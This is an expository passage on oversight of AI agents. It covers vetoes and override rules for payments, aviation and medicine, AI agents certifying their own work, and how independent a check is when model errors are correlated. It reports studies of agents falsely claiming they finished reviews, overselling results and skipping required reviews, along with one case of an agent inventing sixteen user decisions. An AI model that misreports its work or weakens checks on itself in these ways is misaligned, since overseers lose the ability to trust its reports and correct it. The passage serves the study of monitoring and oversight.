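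A pilot can therefore take the aircraft back but cannot steer against the system while it is recovering. The crash at Überlingen shows why a clean handover matters. Either set of orders might have kept the aircraft apart, but following a mix of the two led to the collision. In the accounts department, a director who overrides a block should likewise take over the whole payment. If she releases the money while the agent is still changing the supplier's record, nobody can be sure which account the money will reach.

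### The argument for mutual stopping powers

Outside the cockpit, many people find it natural that a person and a machine should each be able to stop an action and that neither should be able to force one. The argument runs as follows:

1. People and models both let some harmful actions through.
2. Each stops some harmful actions that the other would let through.
3. Wrongly stopping an action usually does less harm than wrongly carrying it out, and is easier to put right.
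4. A mistaken or dishonest party with only a power to stop can therefore do limited damage, while one with a power to force can do as much damage as the action allows.
5. So each party should have the power to stop, and neither should have the power to force.

The first premise is hardly in doubt, but how far the second holds varies. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught little that auto mode had missed. A veto adds more when the clerk who holds it can phone the supplier.

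The third premise carries most of the weight. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting it through if it is, and B the cost of blocking it if it is sound. Stopping is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, or

p > B / (B + H).

If wrongly blocking the 40,000 euro invoice costs 20 euros, holding it makes sense whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 2,000. An unconfirmed change of bank details puts the chance well above that.

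The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, because if nobody can ever force an action, every veto is final. A model that checks 500 payments a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would permanently block about two sound payments a day. The unpaid suppliers would stop delivering, and the harm from wrong stops would no longer be small or easy to put right. The premises support a weaker rule, under which neither party to a disagreement may settle it alone in favour of acting, but a third party with fresh evidence may.

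The argument also requires the company to define what counts as stopping. Suppose the clerk cancels a payment and the agent can veto her cancellation. Using that veto would send the money. Stopping is easy to define for payments, where it means leaving the money in place.

### When stopping does harm

Two aircraft on a collision course cannot pause, and keeping to their present course is the most dangerous choice. This is why aviation gives machines a narrow power to command or carry out a manoeuvre.

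In an emergency service, by contrast, wrongly stopping an action does more harm than wrongly allowing it. Suppose an agent proposes to send an ambulance and a second model suspects a hoax call. Sending the ambulance for nothing ties it up for half an hour, while failing to send it to a real emergency could lead to a death. If the second mistake is 50 times as bad as the first, the formula justifies stopping the ambulance only when the chance of a hoax exceeds 98%. Giving every doubtful checker a veto would be dangerous here. The second model should report its doubts to a dispatcher while the ambulance is on its way.

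In medicine, stopping an agent can itself be dangerous. An agent might adjust a drip that supplies a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure up. If the stop button cuts off the drug, the patient may collapse. A safer button would keep the drip running at the last rate a clinician set, prevent the agent from changing it and call a nurse. The nurse and the agent could then both be allowed to stop a dose change without being able to end the treatment by accident.

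Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop in a safe state but leaves designers to work out what that state is. The Kill Switch bill is more specific. According to Anadolu Agency, it could require developers to move services that depend on a halted model to a backup system or an earlier version. A hospital would need such a backup ready before the order to halt the model arrived. The bill also provides for milder steps before a full shutdown, such as disabling a single capability.

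### Too many vetoes

Giving a veto to everyone with a concern can bring work to a standstill. If ten parties each independently block 5% of sound payments, together they block about 40%. People will then look for a way around the vetoes, as pilots did when they switched off warning systems.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL project, documents an open-source version of Auto-GCAS and lists the system's priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system that constantly interferes will be turned off when the pilot needs it, and one that acts on faulty sensor data could fly a safe aircraft into the ground. Auto-GCAS therefore does nothing if it cannot verify its data.

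A payment model cannot copy that last rule directly, because doing nothing would let the payment through. If it cannot read an invoice, it should pass the case to the clerk. The company can copy the restraint by limiting each veto to a specific subject. The treasury department might be allowed to stop a payment over bank details and the legal department over a disputed contract, but neither could stop one just because the sum seems high.

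Time limits on vetoes help too, provided that when a veto expires, a named person decides whether to pay and the payment doesn't go through automatically. An outsider who wanted to hurt the company could also exploit vetoes by sending it hundreds of fake notices of changed bank details, which would delay payment to every real supplier named in them.

### Four answers to one invoice

Suppose the clerk and the model each answer "go" or "stop" on a payment without seeing the other's answer. Suppose too that each passes 95% of sound payments and 20% of fraudulent ones, that their errors are independent, and that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. Their two answers then change the chance of fraud as follows:

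| Clerk | Model | Chance of fraud | Expected loss if 40,000 euros goes out | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 1 in 22,500 | About 2 euros | The company pays |
| Go | Stop | 1 in 300 | About 134 euros | The money waits, and the director can release it |
| Stop | Go | 1 in 300 | About 134 euros | The money waits, and the director can release it |
| Stop | Stop | 1 in 5 | About 8,200 euros | The money waits, and the company investigates |

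If the clerk and the model both approve a payment, it should go out unless the supplier's bank details have changed. In that case, both may have relied on the same fraudulent email, which would mean their errors are not independent. A fixed rule should hold the money until someone has phoned the supplier.

When a clerk approves a payment that the model has blocked, the block should hold at first. If the clerk could release the money with another click, the block would only be advice, and people often approve what a model has flagged. The clerk should call the supplier and report the result to the finance director, who decides. For a 300 euro invoice, the expected loss is about 1 euro, far less than the 20 euros that a wrong block costs, so the clerk could reasonably release the payment herself after recording a reason.

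**The clerk rejects the payment and the agent approves it.** Again, the money should wait, because the clerk may have heard something that is not in the company's files, such as a rumour that a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The agent may send its evidence to the director, but it may not pay, split the invoice into instalments or try another bank. If the clerk has not resolved the matter within, say, two working days, it should go to the director so that an honest supplier does not wait indefinitely.

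**If both say stop**, even a 300 euro payment should wait. Somebody should restore the old account number, look for other payments to the new one and contact the supplier. The invoice still has about a four in five chance of being sound, so the director needs a way to release the payment. A second manager should have to agree, since the director would be overriding two warnings.

Whenever the director overrides a stop, the payment software should record:

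- the exact payment she released, including the account number
- who or what had stopped it, and the reason given at the time
- who overrode the stop, and when
- the new evidence, such as which number the clerk rang and who answered
- the scope of the override, which should normally be this payment only.

Whoever stopped an action should also be told when the stop is overridden. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, requires pilots to notify the controller when they depart from an instruction because of TCAS, because a controller who doesn't know may give contrary orders. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew did report, but nobody heard them, so the software should ask the clerk to acknowledge the notice. If she still believes the email is false, she can call the bank while there may be time to recall the money.

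Some weeks later, someone should add to each record whether the payment was sound. If suppliers confirm the new details for nearly every payment the model stops, the company should narrow the rule that triggers those stops before the director gets used to releasing payments without reading them.

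## When agents certify their own compliance

A clerk who could stop a payment has little reason to do so if the agent has told her that the supplier confirmed the new account number. Most of what people and other agents know about an agent's work comes from the agent's own reports. Several studies from 2026 compare such reports with records of what the agents did, and the reports are often wrong.

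### Reports, assessments and certificates

An agent that vouches for itself may be making any of three kinds of statement:

- A self-report describes what the agent did, such as "I ran the tests".
- A self-assessment gives the agent's judgment of its own work, such as "this change is safe".
- A self-certification is a certificate about the agent's own conduct, on which others may rely.

A program can easily check many of an agent's reports about its own work. If an agent says it ran the tests, the program can look for the test command in the harness's log, which records every command. But the log doesn't show whether a change is safe, so checking an agent's claim that it is safe means judging the change again.

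A certificate can contain a report or an assessment, but it differs from them in how other people use it. Suppose the payment software releases money whenever the agent sets a field called "bank details verified" to "yes". The agent then has, in practice, the same power of approval as the clerk whose signed form the software required, but over its own payments.

An honest agent can still issue a false certificate, because whatever misleads it about a payment also misleads it about the certificate. If the thief's email has fooled the agent, it may accurately report that it read the email, sincerely judge the payment safe, and set the field to "yes".

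### How a summary becomes a certificate

A company can let an agent certify its own work without ever deciding to. Suppose one agent maintains the supplier records and another pays the invoices:

1. The first agent reads the thief's email, changes the account number and writes in its summary that the new details "appear genuine".
2. The harness gives the summary to the second agent but leaves out the email, because full transcripts are long.
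3. The second agent requests the payment and describes the account as "verified".
4. A manager with 40 requests waiting sees the word "verified" and approves.

The manager thinks somebody has phoned the supplier, but nobody has. The first agent gave only a tentative opinion, which was stated with more certainty as it was passed along and became the basis for a 40,000 euro payment. The manager could have asked for the email, but the summary was meant to save her from reading it.

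Models that read other agents' work can make the same mistake. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. When an agent's messages contained phrases such as "successfully updated", the judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the database had changed. The judges also did poorly when Advani removed the agent's closing message, so confident wording can't fully explain their errors. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

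Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents it starts) without verifying them. A user who reads the final report cannot tell which statements the main agent checked and which it repeated without checking.

### False reports of finished work

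Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, recounts a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to examine and fix. The agent said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

That anecdote is second-hand, but Smyth and colleagues found the same behaviour in a controlled test. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection fitted within the models' text limits, and nothing prevented the agents from reading all of it. A file counted as read if the agent had received even one line unique to that file.

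In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models, the agent left at least one file completely unread. At the end of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

A manager who relied on the agent's claim of a complete review would have been wrong more often than right. The agent made that claim falsely in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if it also claimed a complete review in all 366 of those runs, about 53% of its claims were false, and the share was higher if it did so in fewer.

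The false claims also concealed real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. However, the study used only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims. The rates would probably be lower for a short, easy review.

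*RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that control robots, found that Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it had failed, and Codex in 70.9% of its own. The final camera images the agents had already received were enough to recognise 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

An agent's claim of success is weak evidence if the agent also claims success after most of its failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks, and claims success after every success and after 82.1% of its failures. Only about 55% of its claims are then true, compared with its 50% success rate across all tasks.

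Users notice some false reports in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell. The method can't detect false reports that developers believed, which are the ones most likely to be accepted as certification.

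### Transluce's study of 8,600 sessions

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, addresses that gap in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* by looking for false statements whether or not anyone objected. It used about 8,600 sessions. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers, and the rest were Transluce's own.

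Transluce measured two behaviours, overselling and evading monitoring. An agent oversells if its statements would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better verified, than the transcript supports. It evades monitoring if it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review. This counts as evasion even if the agent tells the user afterwards, so some of the agents counted as evading had been open about what they did.

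Transluce got the idea from Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes agents overselling their work. Greenblatt mentions he often gives agents very hard tasks that are difficult to check, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible. Transluce wanted to know how often it occurs in natural use.

The researchers wrote detailed rules for each behaviour and had Claude Opus 5 apply them to the transcripts. They tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read the cases the model had marked as severe, and revised the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could that each severe verdict was wrong, and decided whether to overturn it.

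A case is severe if it is flagrant or consequential. It is flagrant if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, or if the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent. It is consequential if the agent's actions had serious effects, such as destruction that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code in a live product.

| Sessions | Overselling, any severity | Overselling, severe | Weakened review, any severity | Weakened review, severe |
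|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The severe rates are low per session, but a company that runs 1,000 sessions a week at the public rate would have about 18 cases of severe overselling a week. The 34.7% figure needs more caution because the judge assessed each session at its worst point, so the figure includes peripheral claims and claims that the agent corrected a few messages later.

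### Sixteen decisions that nobody made

One of Transluce's cases is a clear example of self-certification. A user had started a planning procedure in which the agent was supposed to ask about the product's design and record the answers in a file, which other agents would then treat as settled.

The agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken. The agent used it sixteen times, and each time the tool returned an acknowledgement that the user had answered, but not the answer itself. The agent never mentioned the problem. After every empty reply, it attributed a specific choice to the user. It then saved the invented choices in the file and presented a summary of the "decisions captured".

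The user asked where the answers had come from, since nobody had asked any questions. The agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions. Transluce rated the case as severe because it was flagrant, although the damage was small. The file was on a separate branch of the project, and the false record did not last after the user objected.

If the user had not read the summary, the next agents would have built the product on sixteen choices that she had never made. They could have accurately reported that they followed the file, and an auditor who compared the finished product with the recorded decisions would have found no discrepancy.

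### How far the rates can be trusted

One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of weakened review, almost half the total. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions had unusually explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. In some sessions, agents wrote entries in logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit. Excluding these 41 cases leaves about 54, or roughly 1.1% of all public sessions, including this user's.

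The 1.9% rate is also likely to understate evasion, because it includes sessions that required no review. The rate among sessions that did require one must be higher, though Transluce does not report it. The judge also had more difficulty catching false impressions created by omission than false statements.

The study doesn't explain the large gap between the public sessions and Transluce's own. The tasks, users and models all differed. The figures also can't be used to rank the models, because each model handled a different, non-random selection of work.

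Some users may also have been content with a skipped review. In one session, an agent repeatedly put changes into the main version of a project without the required review, and the user simply asked for more changes. Transluce could not tell whether the user hadn't noticed or didn't mind.

Finally, the judge was a Claude model, and about 78% of the public sessions it judged for overselling came from another Claude model, Opus 4.6. The judge read each session as an outsider, which should reduce any favoritism. A model from a different company also reviewed the severe verdicts, but it could only overturn them, not add ones the judge had missed.

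### Models go easy on their own earlier turns

An agent could report everything accurately and still misjudge its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models rate the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own. The tasks included code changes and handling confidential email.

In the coding test, a model wrote a change to a program and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The program's test suite then established whether the change worked. In the baseline condition, the model rated the change when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two conditions, the model rated the change either in the same reply as the change itself or when the change appeared as its own previous turn.

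The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working changes from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working change higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the change appeared | Rating its own change | Rating another model's change |
|---|---|---|
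| A user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | Not the comparison of interest |
| The same reply | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| The model's previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means that the model puts 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order instead of 1. Most of the loss came from broken changes, where a company most needs a strict check. Their ratings rose more than those of working changes.

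Another test used insecure code that a model had written because of planted instructions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when it was presented as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the other direction, with a model rating its own action as riskier, were five to ten times less common. Allowing a model more reasoning did not reliably help.

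Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Removing the author's name from a piece of work therefore helps little. Moving the work into a new conversation helps more, although a separate conversation is only part of what makes a check independent.

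The last column of the table shows why a company could miss the problem. Developers usually test a checker on a set of good and bad examples with known answers, and those examples tend to come from people or other models. Suppose a company tests its agent's self-review on such a set, gets 0.99 and decides to accept any change rated 7 or higher. In use, the agent reviews its own changes and rates more of the broken ones 7 or higher, so the miss rate rises. The company would see the difference only if it tested the agent on changes the agent had just made.

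Companies have good reasons to choose the weaker arrangement. Asking the model "is this correct?" at the end of a conversation is easy to implement and costs less because the model has already processed the text. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models up to GPT-5, so the size of the effect in current agents that work for hours is uncertain. Their tests also don't establish why the effect occurs.

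### Boeing's delegated certification

People have long had to decide how far a party may certify its own work, and the best-known recent failure of self-certification was in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every detail of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing had held an authorisation to select and manage the employees who did this work.

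The Boeing 737 MAX included MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. A single faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018, and another did so on a flight in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing presented MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system, and the FAA delegated much of the assessment to Boeing. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. So the FAA had decided how closely to examine MCAS based partly on Boeing's description of it.

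The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about the simulator result, but none of them told the agency.

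Those employees had reasons to stay silent. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of them reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They knew more about the aircraft than the FAA's staff did, but they worked for the company that wanted it certified.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and their managers may not interfere. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond.

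The FAA has also withdrawn delegated authority from a company and later restored part of it. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This arrangement lets the FAA compare the faults its own inspectors find with those Boeing finds.

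The comparison with AI agents has limits. Boeing's certifiers were different people from the engineers whose work they assessed, and they could have gone to the FAA. An agent that ticks a box about its own payment is assessing its own work. It also doesn't fear a manager, so protecting it from pressure would not address false completion reports or lenient self-review. The rule on assumptions is the reform that carries over best, because in both cases the certifier may share the mistaken belief that caused the danger.

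### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on self-certification, though by companies rather than their agents. Before a company sells a high-risk system, such as one for hiring, it must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company does this itself, through a procedure called internal control.

The company checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that shows compliance with EU rules, and normally registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to agree. A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment.

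There are two main exceptions. An outside body must assess some biometric systems if the company has not fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which often involves an outside body. The European Commission may extend outside assessment to other uses. The Act's preamble describes the current arrangement as suited to an initial phase, while outside assessors have little experience with AI.

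The CE mark on a hiring system means that the seller has signed a statement of compliance, though a company buying the system may conclude that somebody independent has tested it. The statement is still worth something, because the seller must keep the documentation for inspectors and can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act does not forbid the seller from having an agent write the documentation without anyone comparing it with the system, and the statement is worth less when that happens.

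AI developers already publish assessments of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations itself, with contributions from outside testers. The card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which is not an independent opinion. It still reports some unflattering findings, including a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure.

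Because Opus 5 is on sale, other researchers can check some of what Anthropic reports. Smyth and colleagues tested it and found that it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Outsiders usually can't check an agent's report on a single payment inside a company.

### When self-certification is good enough

Self-certification has advantages despite these failures. Whoever did the work usually knows most about it, and an outsider has to spend time catching up. Properly checking a review of 80 files may take almost as long as redoing it. A company that never relied on agents' statements about their own work would lose much of the benefit of using them.

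Among people, occasional inspections can make self-certification work. Suppose a false certificate would save someone g, an inspector catches a false certificate with probability p, and the penalty is F. Lying then doesn't pay if

p × F > g.

If a false signature saves a company 1,000 euros and inspectors catch one in 20, the penalty has to exceed 20,000 euros to deter false signing. The inspectors can leave most certificates unexamined because any of them could be checked.

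This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to agents. A company that checks 5% of an agent's certificates catches about 5% of the false ones, but the agent has no savings or career to lose, so the checks may not make it more careful with the rest. The company can withdraw the agent's permissions, and the developer can try to train the behaviour away, but training has not solved the problem so far. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI trained its models to admit failure after an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

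A company can more safely rely on an agent's statement if it comes with evidence that the agent did not write. In an example from Transluce, an agent reported that 256 tests had passed, and the test program's output showed the same number. The user could confirm the result by running the same command. The number would have been much weaker evidence if the agent had also been able to edit the tests.

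It also helps if someone affected by the result can see it. In Advani's data, false claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could verify the result independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to verify may not explain the whole gap.

Whether an agent should certify its own compliance depends as much on the stakes as on the evidence. An agent can reasonably certify that it has tidied a folder if the company keeps a backup and checks a few folders each week. If an agent falsely certifies that a 40,000 euro payment followed the rules, the company may find out too late for the bank to recall the money.

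An agent's admissions deserve more trust than its claims of success. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that admitted an incomplete review had missed 77% of the planted defects, although this is partly because the defects in one scenario were hard to find. A manager would have been right to order another review after such an admission. A company can therefore hold a payment automatically when an agent says it could not confirm the bank details, without automatically releasing payments when an agent says it did confirm them.

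The accounts agent can be allowed to report that the supplier's new account number differs from the one on file, because a program can quickly repeat the comparison. It should not be able to certify that the supplier confirmed the change. The payment software should accept that statement only from the person who called the supplier, in a field the agent cannot edit.

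## What makes a check independent

A check is independent if the checker's errors and interests are not tied to those of the party being checked. The supplier's answer on the phone is stronger evidence than the agent's assurance because the thief who wrote the email has no influence over it.

### Five lines of separation

A checker can be separate from the agent it checks in its context, its model or method, its evidence, its interests and its appointment. Many checks are separate in only some of these ways.

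| Line | What it requires | How a check fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The checker starts from the original request and records, without the agent's conversation or summary | A reviewer reads "details confirmed" first and looks less carefully |
| Model or method | A different model, a person or a fixed program does the checking | A second copy of the model accepts the thief's email for the same reason as the first |
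| Evidence | The checker uses facts that neither the agent nor anyone who may have misled it can alter | A program compares the payment with a supplier record that the agent has just edited |
| Interests | The checker gains nothing from a particular answer | A reviewer with a bonus for prompt payment lets a doubtful invoice through |
| Appointment | Someone other than the party under examination chooses the checker, sets her task and can dismiss her | The manager responsible for the agent tells the auditor which payments to examine |

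A check that is separate from the agent in every other way can still fail if it relies on the same evidence. Suppose the treasury department hires a clerk to check changes of bank details. She has never seen the agent's conversation and, as a person, does not share the model's tendencies. Her pay does not depend on how many invoices go out, and the accounts manager cannot dismiss her. To check the email about the 40,000 euro invoice, she calls the phone number under its signature. The thief answers and confirms the new account, so the company loses the money.

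Models rate their own work more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn. Reviewing the work in a separate context helps, and this is the easiest separation to arrange because it takes only a new session, but the gain may be small. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. He scored each review on a scale that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. All the scores were low. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the fresh-session score.

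A checker can be more or less separate from the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, those of a model from the same family, and those of a model from another family. Interests also affect independence, since a model's training may have rewarded finishing tasks, and an agent and a checker bought from the same vendor are subject to the same commercial pressures.

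An independent checker can still be bad at catching errors. Someone who decides each payment by tossing a coin is independent in all five ways. The people in Anthropic's tester study were separate from the approving model, but they stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands it had missed.

### The cost of shared errors

Suppose two checkers must both approve an action, and each misses a harmful one with probability b. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A harmful action then gets past both with probability

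b² + ρb(1 − b).

The first term is the figure for unrelated errors. Both checkers cannot miss an action more often than one of them does, so the figure can rise from b² to at most b. The distance between those two is b(1 − b), and ρ determines how much of it is added. With a miss rate of 20%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Harmful actions that pass both | Out of 100 harmful actions, how many the second checker adds to the catch |
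|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

In general the second checker adds b(1 − b)(1 − ρ) to the share of frauds caught, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain the company hoped for. If false alarms are correlated to the same degree, she also blocks half as many additional sound payments, so the threshold at which a second approval becomes worthwhile doesn't change, leaving out her time. But her salary is the same, so each additional fraud she catches costs twice as much.

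Correlated errors weaken a pair of good checkers proportionally more than a pair of poor ones. If each checker misses only 1% of harmful actions and their errors are unrelated, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 50 in 10,000 do. A company that multiplies two small miss rates and reports the product to its board could therefore understate the risk by a factor of 50.

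### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

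These figures show that when models fail, they tend to fail in the same way. The correlation in the formula instead measures whether they fail on the same cases, which is what matters for a yes-or-no approval. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models to choose the better of two responses and comparing the choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, the formula predicts that two such judges would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% for independent judges.

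Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. In the data of Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, errors had a correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in the other. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, though even 0.34 is far from independence.

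The trend is also unfavourable, because more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this after controlling for the models' developer and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Neither study establishes why the mistakes become more similar.

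Some companies respond by polling more models. Statisticians use the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) to convert a panel of n judges with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
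| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim: 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim: 6 leading and 5 small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding judges cannot raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 for Kohli's panel. All nine of his models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

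A panel's vote can even be less accurate than the panel's best model. On questions about Colombian law, 15 models voting together got 84.3% right and the best one alone got 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, so voting sometimes helps, but a company has to test that on its own cases.

The highest figure comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human range comes from other research on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

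A further problem arises when one model checks another, because the checker sees only the kinds of mistakes that the agent makes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and the markers favoured models similar to themselves even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism, which is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. So if a company measures a checker's miss rate on a mix of bad payments, it will probably underestimate the rate for bad payments that a similar agent proposes.

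Adding a weaker model can help. Errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07 in the tests by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim. For two checkers with different miss rates, the formula becomes

b₁b₂ + ρ√(b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂)).

By this arithmetic, two of their six leading models would both be wrong in about 5.5% of cases. A leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 4.8%, even though the small models are wrong a third of the time. A model that is wrong so often would block far too many sound payments if its approval were compulsory, but it could still be useful for choosing which payments a person should look at.

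All these measurements come from questions, comparisons and forecasts. Nobody has published the equivalent for models approving payments, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Until a company has measured it, the safest assumption is that a second model adds roughly half as much as an independent check would. Disagreement between models is a good reason to involve a person, but agreement alone should not be enough to approve a payment of 40,000 euros.

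### Conditions and programs

The most independent checks often involve no second opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do scientific research, ranks the signals that can verify a result. It puts formal proof checkers first, then tests that a computer can run and physical measurements, with human judgment, weak signals and a model's opinion at the bottom.

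A company can move up this ranking by writing down what counts as success before the agent starts, then testing the real result against it. "The invoice is settled" is too vague. A better condition is that the bank's receipt shows 40,000 euros in the account that the supplier confirmed by phone, for goods that the warehouse has received. The test uses the receipt, not the agent's report. Setting the condition beforehand also prevents the agent, or a manager in a hurry, from choosing an easier one that the result happens to meet.

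A written condition for when a task counts as finished catches false reports of finished work. It misses whatever its writer forgot, so if the writer didn't require goods to have reached the warehouse, an invoice for goods that never arrived would pass. If a payment can't be reversed, the company also has to check the account number before sending the money. The main drawback is that an accountant has to spend time on a condition for each type of task, and for a vague, one-off task the condition may be impossible to write.

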